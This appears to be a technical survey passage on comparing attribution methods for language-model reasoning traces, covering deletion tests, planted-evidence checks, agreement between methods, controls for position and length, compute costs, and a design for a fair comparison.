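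Details of the calculation can affect the result. Liang and colleagues, for example, don't let the curve rise again after it has fallen, so if removing one token disrupts the model's output and removing the next one restores it, the curve stays at the low value.

### AttriCoT

AttriCoT, which Wei and colleagues at IBM Research published in June 2026, scores pieces of the trace as well as the prompt. It splits the prompt into sentences or lines and the trace at blank lines, merging neighbouring steps if there are more than 100. It then deletes each piece in turn, runs the model over the remaining text, and records the mean log-probability per token of every later piece. Finally, AttriCoT fits a linear model for each later piece *t*:

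$$\frac{1}{|y_t|}\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{i} w_{i,t}\, z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the earlier piece *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight $w_{i,t}$ is that piece's attribution score.

In the default version, the linear model adds nothing to leave-one-out. The full text and the single deletions give exactly as many distinct measurements as there are unknowns, so each weight equals the drop that leave-one-out measures. The fit matters only in a variant that also deletes random pairs, which doubles the number of runs. With 100 pieces there are 4,950 possible pairs, so 100 extra runs have only a 2 percent chance of including a particular pair of duplicates. The variant improved the results by about 1 percent at most.

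The scores show some plausible patterns. A step's importance to later steps falls quickly over the first few steps and then levels off. The prompt matters most at the start of the trace, then less, and then more again between about 50 and 80 percent of the way through. Wei and colleagues interpret this later rise as the model checking its answer against the question, but have not yet confirmed it.

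To test the rankings, they took each later piece in turn, removed up to 20 percent of the pieces before it in order of importance, and plotted the drop in its mean log-probability. Because this curve shows the drop, a larger area is better. They used four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. These are the areas for GSM8K, and only figures in the same column are comparable:

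| Ranking | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| *Thought Anchors* masking, no logarithm | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| *Thought Anchors* masking, with logarithm | 183.3 | 169.5 | 116.1 | 98.5 |
| Best ranking from a prompted model | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Single-layer attention shortcut | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

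AttriCoT beat the stronger masking version by 3 to 19 percent on this dataset. Across all five datasets, it led in 19 of 20 model-dataset pairs. The exception was Qwen3-8B on the logic puzzles, where masking scored 292.4 and AttriCoT 291.7, a difference well within the standard errors of about 3.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues describe averaging the logarithms of the divergences. Doing so made the masking ranking worse for all four models, which fits the concern that the logarithm understates links where the model copies a single number. Wei and colleagues note that the code released with the paper doesn't take the logarithm.

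### Judging deletion by deletion

Wei and colleagues didn't test any gradient method. AttriCoT also had an advantage because it computes its scores the same way the test does, by deleting text and measuring the mean log-probability. When the test removes only one piece, no other method can score higher than AttriCoT, because its top piece is by definition the one whose removal causes the largest drop. For a piece with five to nine predecessors, the 20 percent limit allows only one removal.

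The comparison with masking shows how much a method gains from sharing the test's target. Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to a sentence, but Wei and colleagues' version of their method appears to delete the text, since it has to realign the tokens shifted by the removal. If so, the two methods make the same deletions and differ in what they measure afterwards. AttriCoT measures the log-probability of the words in the trace, while the masking method measures the divergence over all possible next tokens. The divergence has no sign, so a piece that made the later text less likely can still rank near the top, and removing it lowers the test curve. In that case, AttriCoT's lead is evidence that its target suits the test, not that deletion is better than blocking attention.

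Some of the prompted rankings also drew on AttriCoT. The best one for DS-Llama-8B came from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, which was given an example ranking produced by AttriCoT. Its area was 135.8 with the example and 96.2 without it.

This kind of test is still useful because deleting a passage directly measures how much less probable the stored text would be without it. A method that predicts this drop badly is a bad method for that question. The test also removes up to 20 percent of the pieces together, whereas AttriCoT removed them one at a time. A ranking based on single removals can fail here if the text contains duplicates. AttriCoT led by 12 to 21 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with long traces, so its advantage doesn't come only from the first removal. But the masking method also removes one piece at a time, so the comparison can't show how much duplicates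 hurt either method.

A method that imitates deletion can also fail the test. The attention shortcut in the table removes a piece from one layer's attention and estimates the effect without running most of the later layers. Its areas were about half of AttriCoT's or less.

One objection to this test is that it shares the method's side effects. If deleting a sentence leaves a later "this" with nothing to refer to, AttriCoT gives that sentence a high score, and the test then confirms the score. The test also keeps the later words fixed, so a method that measures reach (c) could do worse on the test even if it correctly gave a high rank to a step like sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, which proposed a new approach.

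Testing a ranking with another kind of removal is one way to check for circularity. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an image method directly on deletion and insertion scores, then tests it with ROAD, which fills the removed regions with noisy estimates instead of leaving a visible hole. The method had the best ROAD score in a comparison on 5,000 images. Its rankings also marked out the objects in the images about as well as those of a method that runs a separate optimization for every image. It therefore seems to have learned more than the peculiarities of the deletion and insertion tests. However, ROAD, like the deletion test, removes the regions the method ranks highest, and these results cover only images, not text.

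### A test where perturbation does badly

Leave-one-out looks much weaker in Liang and colleagues' evaluation of DeltaTrace, which divides a measured change in log-probability among the prompt's tokens. They compared seven methods on Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues released with FlashTrace. They label leave-one-out "Perturbation" in their table. ReAGent replaces words with plausible alternatives from a helper model, and context length probing (CLP) measures how the prediction changes as the model sees more of the text. Lower scores are better for RISE and MAS, and higher scores are better for recovery.

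| Method | MATH: RISE | MATH: MAS | HotpotQA: RISE | HotpotQA: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 0.380 | 0.520 | 0.133 | 35% |
| ReAGent | 0.388 | 0.536 | 0.145 | 35% |
| CLP | 0.362 | 0.491 | 0.101 | 65% |
| IFR | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.075 | 85% |
| AttnLRP | 0.368 | 0.524 | 0.155 | 88% |
| FlashTrace | 0.349 | 0.446 | 0.033 | 75% |
| DeltaTrace | 0.232 | 0.332 | 0.028 | 85% |

DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on 10 of the 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11.

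Perturbation probably does so badly mainly because its target score differs from what the test measures. Its RISE and MAS figures match those Pan and colleagues had already published. Pan and colleagues scored the prompt by its effect on the answer alone, leaving the reasoning in place, whereas the test measured the probability of the reasoning and the answer together.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. One sentence of a prompt gives the figures for a problem, and another asks for a whole number. Once the reasoning repeats the figures, the answer hardly needs them from the prompt:

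| Sentence removed | Drop for the reasoning | Drop for the answer | Drop for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 8.0 nats | 0.1 nats | 8.1 nats |
| Whole-number request | 1.0 nats | 0.5 nats | 1.5 nats |

Leave-one-out on the answer ranks the whole-number request first. If the effects are additive, this order has an area of 0.67 in a test on the full response. The same method applied to the full response would rank the figures first and get an area of 0.33.

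DeltaTrace's setup, by contrast, matched the test. For this test it explained the log-probability of the full response, and its reference run replaced the prompt tokens with end-of-sequence tokens, as the test does. The total it divides among the tokens is the difference the test uses to rescale the curve. The table is therefore as circular in DeltaTrace's favour as Wei and colleagues' test is in AttriCoT's.

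Perturbation was also at a disadvantage because Pan and colleagues, to save computation on long texts, removed whole sentences and gave every token in a sentence the same score. The test removes tokens, so it favors a method that can single out the one number that matters in a 20-token sentence.

| | Test of AttriCoT | Test of DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the ranking | Prompt and earlier trace | Prompt only |
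| Pieces | Sentences, lines or paragraphs | Tokens |
| Removal | Deletes the text | Inserts end-of-sequence tokens |
| Output tested | Each later piece separately | The full response |
| Amount removed | Up to 20 percent | Everything, in 20 steps |
| What leave-one-out had scored | The same output as the test | The answer only |

Correcting the target and the size of the pieces would help leave-one-out, perhaps enough to change its place in the seven-method table. Other differences could hurt AttriCoT on DeltaTrace's test. A test that removes everything gives more weight to duplicates, which leave-one-out scores near zero and DeltaTrace does not. Traces also tend to repeat results more than prompts do, so DeltaTrace might have an advantage on traces too. Neither study compares AttriCoT with a gradient or propagation method on the same trace, so one can't combine their results into a single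 ranking.

### Text the model would hardly ever meet

Removing the top-ranked text often leaves a passage no one would write, so the output may become less probable because the passage is strange, not because it lacks information. Hooker and colleagues raised this problem for image classifiers in 2019 and proposed retraining the model on the altered inputs before measuring the effect. Hase and colleagues made a related argument in 2021 and suggested including incomplete inputs in the model's original training. Both remedies are impractical for a large reasoning model, and retraining would also produce a different model from the one that wrote the trace.

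Using the same kind of removal for every ranking cancels out only part of the strangeness in a comparison, contrary to a common reply. Deleting a 20-token sentence usually leaves readable text, while deleting 20 tokens from 20 different sentences damages all of them. A method that scatters its top scores may therefore get a better deletion curve just because it damages more sentences. This could be another reason token-level methods did better than perturbation in Liang and colleagues' test.

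Random controls help if they remove text in the same pattern as the ranked deletions. For example, Chang's check on DRTC's top chunks used random chunks at matching positions. Insertion tests, which restore the top-ranked text first, also help. Their partial texts are unnatural in a different way from those left by deletion, so a ranking that does well on both tests is more credible. Filling the gap with plausible words keeps the text natural, but the new words have their own effects.

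### Soft tests and how much text they keep

The ReAGent paper addresses the off-distribution problem with soft tests, which remove tokens at random instead of cutting the text at a fixed rank. Each token has a score between 0 and 1. The sufficiency test keeps the token's embedding with that probability, otherwise sets it to zero, and measures how far the remaining tokens restore the original prediction. The comprehensiveness test reverses the probabilities, so that high-scoring tokens are usually removed, and measures how much the prediction changes.

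*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in this procedure. A method that gives tokens higher scores on average keeps more of them, which usually brings the prediction closer to the original. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, integrated gradients kept 18 tokens on average and achieved a sufficiency of 0.089, while random token scores kept 80 and achieved 0.132. Of the seven real methods compared, only Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan developed, beat random scores. It kept 62 tokens and achieved 0.138.

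Their correction raises each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens, π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method scores four tokens 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, while another scores them 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. Both rank the tokens in the same order, but the original test would keep an average of 2 tokens for the first method and 1.2 for the second. With π set to 0.3, the correction squares the first method's scores and leaves the second's unchanged, so the two sets of scores become identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

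With the correction, random scores came last for sufficiency in both models tested, averaged over five datasets. They averaged 0.427 in one model, compared with 0.459 to 0.505 for the real methods, and 0.365 in the other, compared with 0.419 to 0.467. The comprehensiveness test still barely separated real methods from chance. Random scores beat three of the eight real methods in one model. In the other, they beat two and tied with a third, and all nine averages were between 0.49 and 0.52. Grad-ELLM came first on this test in both models, though again its developers designed the test. On one dataset, most methods beat random scores only when the target share π was above about half.

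The correction controls how many tokens remain, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that inputs with some embeddings set to zero may still differ from the model's usual inputs. Their experiments used classification and short generation tasks, not long reasoning traces.

Ordinary deletion curves avoid this bias when they remove the same number of tokens for every method, as Liang and colleagues do. Wei and colleagues instead remove the same number of pieces, which vary in length. Removing 20 percent of the pieces therefore deletes more text when the ranking favours long paragraphs.

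### What planted evidence can show

In a needle-in-a-haystack task, the experimenter hides one or more sentences in a long unrelated text. Each sentence assigns a value to a key, and the experimenter asks the model for some of the values. Recovery is the share of the planted tokens that appear among the top-ranked tokens, often the top 10 percent. With a 10 percent cutoff, even a perfect ranking can recover only a quarter of the planted tokens if they make up 40 percent of the text.

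Which method scores higher can depend on which tokens are ranked. On the same variable-tracking task, again with a limit of 10 percent, Pan and colleagues reported that FlashTrace recovered 70 percent of the evidence and AttnLRP 21 percent. Liang and colleagues reported 72 percent for FlashTrace and 83 percent for AttnLRP. They ranked only tokens in the body of the passage, while Pan and colleagues appear to have ranked the whole prompt. If AttnLRP gives its highest scores to the question, those tokens would use up much of the 10 percent when the whole prompt is ranked, but none of it when only the passage is. Liang and colleagues also ran FlashTrace with more rounds of tracing.

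Recovery and deletion curves can also favor different methods. When the question asked for several keys, DeltaTrace recovered more of the planted tokens than FlashTrace, but its RISE was worse. With four keys, DeltaTrace recovered 47 percent with a RISE of 0.145, while FlashTrace recovered 40 percent with a RISE of 0.113. Recovery gives equal credit for every token in a planted sentence, including words like "the", whereas a deletion curve falls fastest when the top-ranked tokens carry the information.

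On HotpotQA, AttnLRP had the best recovery of the seven methods but the worst RISE score. Recovery here is the share of 48 questions for which the top-ranked sentences included every fact the dataset lists as necessary. The two AttnLRP figures may describe different versions of the method, because the RISE figure matches the one Pan and colleagues had already published, while the recovery figure comes from a newer comparison.

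Planted evidence is a useful check on scores for the prompt. The experimenter knows that the model needed the planted value, because it was arbitrary and appeared nowhere else. No one knows this about a step in a reasoning trace, because the model wrote every step itself, may have stated the result several times, and might have reached its answer without any one step. Even in a prompt, the facts that a dataset like HotpotQA marks as necessary are those a human reader would need, and the model may have answered from memory.

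Attribution is also easier in needle tasks than in reasoning traces. A planted sentence stands out from the unrelated text around it, so a method that highlights unusual passages could find it without detecting any influence on the answer. The steps of a solution are harder to tell apart because they all concern the same problem and often contain the same numbers. Needle tasks also mostly test whether a method can find the source of a copied value. A decision to try another approach supplies no value to copy, so even finding every planted sentence wouldn't show that a method scores such steps correctly.

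An experimenter could plant a wrong number in the reasoning trace and check whether a method attributes the answer to it. But von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models usually recover from wrong steps. A low score for the planted number could then mean that the method missed its influence, or that the number did not affect the answer.

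## How should a fair comparison be run?

Two methods applied to the same trace will usually rank its chunks differently, and people who rely on these rankings rarely have a good way to choose between them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose. The researchers then compared six methods on a news-text classifier. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists.

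### Agreement is not accuracy

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) argue in *Order in the Court* against trusting a method because it agrees best with the others. They compared integrated gradients with LIME, which fits a linear model to the effects of randomly removing words, and with several related methods. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of words two methods put in the same order. Agreement averaged 0.43 for an older recurrent network but 0.11 for a transformer. Neely and colleagues conclude that rank correlation can't measure quality unless the true ranking is known, because several different rankings may describe a model equally well.

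These averages exclude pairs of methods built on the same algorithm, such as integrated gradients and a variant of it, which had a correlation of up to 0.97. A vote among methods for reasoning traces would have the same problem, because gradient times input and integrated gradients would count as two votes even though both use the model's derivatives.

Later papers differ on how seriously the methods disagree. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) argues that rank correlation exaggerates the disagreement, because tiny differences between scores can reorder many words. Suppose one method scores five chunks 2.00, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, and another scores them 2.00, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11. Their rank correlation is 0, but their Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is above 0.99. The paper therefore recommends Pearson. In a reasoning trace, however, the large score may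 belong to the sentence that states the answer, and two methods that agree only about that sentence would look almost identical by Pearson correlation. Reporting both correlations avoids relying on either alone.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) also finds that similar explanations can have nearly unrelated rankings, but it concludes that researchers shouldn't use agreement as a test. Agreement also varies with the pair of methods. In *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of news summaries, the rank correlation between attention weights and DeepLIFT was 0.64, while LIME agreed less with the other methods. DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference input. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a training objective, so high agreement may result from how developers trained the model.

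Correlating a low-compute method with resampling is more informative than correlating two low-compute methods, because it shows how well the method predicts what the model writes after a sentence is removed. A low correlation doesn't mean the method is wrong about fixed text, which has to be tested separately.

### Matching the settings

All methods should score the same stored traces, divided into the same chunks. If the comparison includes resampling, sentences are the practical chunks to use because resampling replaces one sentence at a time.

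The target should be the log-probability of the answer the model gave, whether or not it was correct. Resampling can use nearly the same target, the logarithm of the share of continuations that end in the original answer. The change in this logarithm gives a signed score, as in the pens example, whereas the divergence that Bogdan and colleagues compute from the same continuations has no sign. If no continuation reaches the original answer, the logarithm is undefined, so one can add half a count for that answer and half for all others.

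Chang used the same chunks for every method but used the same directional target only "where applicable". Wei and colleagues divide the target by its length in tokens. This doesn't affect the ranking for a single target, but it affects rankings averaged over targets of different lengths.

The reference input can also be the same for gradients and occlusion. If occlusion replaces a chunk *C* with end-of-sequence tokens, the matching gradient score is

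$$s_C = \sum_{i \in C} g_i \cdot (e_i - e'_i)$$

where $e'_i$ is the end-of-sequence embedding. This estimates the drop in the target that occlusion measures, so one can compare the two directly in nats. Ordinary gradient times input sets $e'_i$ to zero and estimates the effect of a different replacement.

Some differences will remain, and the comparison should state them:

| Method | Reach | Difference from occlusion with the same filler |
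|---|---|---|
| Gradient times (input − reference) | (b) | Estimates the change from a slope |
| Integrated gradients | (b) | Moves all chunks towards the reference together |
| Attention masking at all later positions | (b) | Uses no filler, and other text gets the freed attention |
| Activation patching | (b), or part of it | Needs a replacement text of equal length |
| Resampling | (c) | Uses the model's own replacements and lets later text change |

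Integrated gradients would match occlusion exactly if it moved one chunk at a time, because its scores add up to the measured change. Apart from numerical error, any difference between their scores therefore comes from moving the chunks together.

Resampling differs from occlusion in what replaces a sentence and in letting the later text change. To separate these effects, one can insert the replacement sentences the model wrote during resampling into the stored trace, one at a time, and measure the log-probability of the answer with the later text unchanged, as in occlusion. If these "spliced" scores agree with occlusion but not with resampling, the changes in later text are the likely reason the two methods disagree.

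### Signed or absolute scores

Here is an invented example in which one method gives signed changes in log-probability and the other gives divergences, which can't be negative:

| Chunk | Signed method | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | 1.8 |
| B | +0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | +0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| E | −1.5 | 1.2 |

If we rank the first method by its signed scores, E comes last, but the divergence puts it second, so the rank correlation is 0.4. If we rank by absolute score, both methods give the order A, E, B, C, D, and the correlation is 1. The comparison should therefore use absolute scores when either method's scores are unsigned. When both are signed, it should report the correlations for both signed and absolute scores.

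Krishna and colleagues make a similar distinction for top-ranked lists. Their "feature agreement" is the share of the top *k* items, ranked by absolute score, that two methods have in common, and "sign agreement" counts only the shared items whose signs also match. Reporting both would help show whether activation patching found the same chunks as DRTC but with opposite signs.

The order of removal also matters for outcome tests. Removing E makes the answer more likely, so a test of which chunks supported the answer should remove them in order of signed score, starting with A and B.

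### Position and length as rival explanations

Two methods may agree only because both favour text near the answer. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) found that when language models predict the next word, much of the attribution goes to the most recent words. Some of its results also had a second peak at the start of the text.

A method that gives nearby text more credit isn't necessarily wrong, because that text may matter more. But being near the end doesn't guarantee a large influence. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025), researchers inserted a hint into a model's reasoning to change its answer. With R1-Llama-8B, this succeeded 60 percent of the time when the hint was at the beginning and 67 percent when it was at the end. A method that gave the early hint almost no credit would be wrong in many of these cases.

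Every comparison should include a baseline that ranks chunks by their distance from the target, nearest first. This ranking needs no model runs. If a method can't beat it, the method's scores are of little use for that test. A second ranking, with the longest chunks first, shows whether a method does better than length alone.

A fair comparison should also report results separately by the distance between the cause and the output. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) tests whether methods can find the step that caused an AI agent's later behaviour. Both methods it tested did better when the cause came immediately before the behaviour than when other steps came between them. An average over all cases therefore depends on how many of these easier cases the benchmark contains.

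Distance can also affect scores in opposing ways that partly cancel out. Bogdan and colleagues point out that later sentences compete with more earlier text for attention, which lowers their receiver-head scores, but are also closer to the sentences that follow, which raises those scores. They see no reason why the two effects should be equal. They left out the nearest four sentences but made no other correction for position, because they found no sign in exploratory checks that position invalidated their results.

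Outcome tests need random chunks that match each top-ranked chunk in length and distance from the answer. Chang's random chunks came from the same quarter of the trace as the top chunk. But a quarter of a 150-sentence trace is about 37 sentences, so a random match for the second-to-last sentence could be more than 30 sentences further back. Narrower ranges near the answer would fix this. If a trace has no suitable match for a top-ranked chunk, leaving that chunk out of the test is better than comparing it with a much shorter or more distant one.

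### Removing the effect of nearness

A partial correlation estimates how far two rankings agree once the effect of a third is removed. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two methods, and $r_{13}$ and $r_{23}$ are their correlations with nearness, it is

$$r_{12 \cdot 3} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{13}\,r_{23}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{13}^2)(1 - r_{23}^2)}}$$

Suppose two methods have a correlation of 0.53 with each other, as gradient times input and DRTC did in Chang's comparison, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with nearness. The second figure is invented. The partial correlation is then

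$$\frac{0.53 - 0.6 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.6^2} = \frac{0.17}{0.64} \approx 0.27$$

About half of the apparent agreement disappears. If both methods had a correlation of 0.73 with nearness, almost none would be left.

The correction can also raise the correlation between two methods. If one method favours early chunks (a correlation of −0.2 with nearness) and the other favours late ones (a correlation of 0.4), a raw correlation of 0.53 between the methods becomes a partial correlation of 0.68. This could happen with DRTC, whose formula favours early chunks.

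Partial correlation removes real influence along with bias when nearby text matters more, so a comparison should also report the ordinary correlation. It also assumes that scores rise or fall steadily with distance, so it doesn't fully correct for scores that peak at both ends. Comparing only chunks at similar distances avoids that assumption. To correct for length as well, one can fit each method's ranks to distance and length together and correlate the residuals.

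### Comparing costs

Consider a trace with 150 sentences and 3,000 tokens. When resampling starts from a random sentence, the model has about 1,500 tokens left to write on average, so 100 continuations per sentence come to

$$150 \times 100 \times 1{,}500 = 22.5 \text{ million tokens}$$

Each sentence needs only one set of continuations, because the set generated by replacing sentence 8 also shows what happens when sentence 7 is kept.

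For a rough comparison, we can count each backward pass as two forward passes and ignore the prompt:

| Method | Runs per trace | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 forward and 1 backward | 9,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 50 forward and 50 backward | 450,000 |
| Occlusion or attention masking | 151 forward | 453,000 |
| Spliced replacements, 10 per sentence | 1,500 forward | 4.5 million |
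| Resampling, 100 per sentence | 15,000 continuations | 22.5 million |

By this count, resampling takes about 50 times as much computation as occlusion and 2,500 times as much as gradient times input. The practical gap is often larger, because a model can process stored text all at once but must generate new text one token at a time. Studies should therefore report running time and memory too, as Chang does for DRTC. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DRTC took a median of 12 seconds per trace and used just under 5 gigabytes of GPU memory.

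Giving each method the same amount of computation prevents one from scoring higher only because it used more. Occlusion on one trace takes as much computation as gradient times input on 50 traces, or as generating 300 continuations for one trace. Those 300 continuations amount to only two per sentence, far too few to estimate how often each answer occurs.

Matching the number of model calls is not enough for a fair comparison, because some calls take more computation than others. Wei and colleagues gave AttriCoT and attention masking about the same number of forward passes, and separately reported the version of AttriCoT that used twice as many. Ranking by prompted models took a similar number of calls, but each call generated text and so took more computation.

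Plotting each method's accuracy against the compute it uses is more useful than naming a single winner. Liu and colleagues evaluate AttriBoT's shortcuts this way, checking whether any alternative is both faster and closer to the full model's scores. For reasoning traces, resampling should be plotted at several sample sizes, such as 5, 20 and 100 continuations per sentence, because it becomes more accurate with more samples. Gradient times input would be a single point, since repeating it gives the same scores.

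### Statistics

Correlations between methods' scores should be calculated within each trace and then averaged. Suppose two methods both give large scores to every chunk of one trace and small scores to every chunk of another. Pooling the chunks would produce a high correlation even if the two methods' rankings within each trace were unrelated.

The confidence interval should be calculated over traces, because chunks of the same trace aren't independent. Bogdan and colleagues do this when they compare masking with resampling. Their average correlation of 0.20 has a 95 percent interval of 0.12 to 0.27 over 20 traces, which implies a standard deviation between traces of about 0.17. With the same variation, an interval of ±0.05 would take about 45 traces and one of ±0.03 about 125. Calculating the interval over problems would be safer still, because their traces come in pairs from the same problem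 and the traces in a pair may have similar features.

Researchers should choose settings on one set of traces and report results on another. These settings include the reference input, the number of integration points and the rule for turning token scores into chunk scores. Wei and colleagues partly follow this practice. They tried many versions of the competing methods on GSM8K and tested the stronger ones on four other datasets. But for the attention shortcut, they tried several layers on GSM8K and reported the best one on the same data, which makes the shortcut look somewhat better than it is.

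A comparison also needs several models, because Neely and colleagues found that agreement can be far lower in one architecture than in another. It should report results separately for correct and incorrect answers, because the same kind of sentence can have opposite effects in the two cases. For example, a sentence that checks the work may lower the probability of a wrong final answer but raise the probability of a correct one. Averaging the two could hide both effects. Wei and colleagues list the effect of answer correctness as a question for future work.

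### A concrete design

A researcher could collect 500 traces from each of three reasoning models from different families, half with correct answers and half with incorrect ones. For each model, the researcher would use 100 traces to choose settings and the other 400 to produce the results, keeping each problem in only one set. The researcher would choose the main measure before looking at the results. A good choice is the correlation between each method's scores and signed resampling scores, after correcting for nearness and length.

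The methods that need less compute would run on all 400 traces. These include gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, attention masking, and the nearest-first and longest-first rankings. With this many traces, the interval for an average correlation between two methods would be about ±0.02 if correlations vary as much as they did between masking and resampling. That is narrow enough to compare correct with incorrect answers and short traces with long ones.

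Resampling would cover 40 of the 400 traces per model, one correct and one incorrect for each of 20 problems that the model solves 25 to 75 percent of the time. At 3,000 tokens per trace, the three models would generate 2.7 billion tokens in total. One GPU generating 5,000 tokens per second across many parallel continuations would take about 150 hours. The interval for each model would be roughly ±0.05, or wider if traces about the same problem give similar results.

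When computing the correlation, the researcher should leave out sentences that come after the answer has settled, and must then rank every other method, including nearest-first, on the same remaining sentences. The researcher should also record how often a removed idea comes back later, as Macar and colleagues do.

The outcome test would take the five chunks that each method ranks as the strongest support for the answer and compare each one with random chunks of similar length and distance. One part of the test would replace all five chunks, keep the later text fixed, and measure the drop in the answer's log-probability. It should use both end-of-sequence tokens and spliced replacements, so that a method can't win only because the test removes text the way the method does. The other part would use the same chunks' resampling scores, which needs no new continuations because resampling has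 already scored every sentence in those traces.

Some sentences will be in resampling's own top five partly because of random noise, and testing them with the same continuations would count that noise as a real effect. The researcher can avoid this by using half of the continuations to choose the sentences and the other half to measure their effects. This also sets a realistic standard for the other methods, because it shows how well a ranking from 50 continuations per sentence predicts the results from another 50.

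If gradient times input does well with fixed text but no better than nearest-first under resampling, the spliced scores can help explain why. If gradient times input predicts the spliced scores well, its estimates are good for fixed text, and its failure under resampling probably comes from changes in what the model writes next. If it predicts occlusion well but not the spliced scores, the choice of replacement is the more likely cause.
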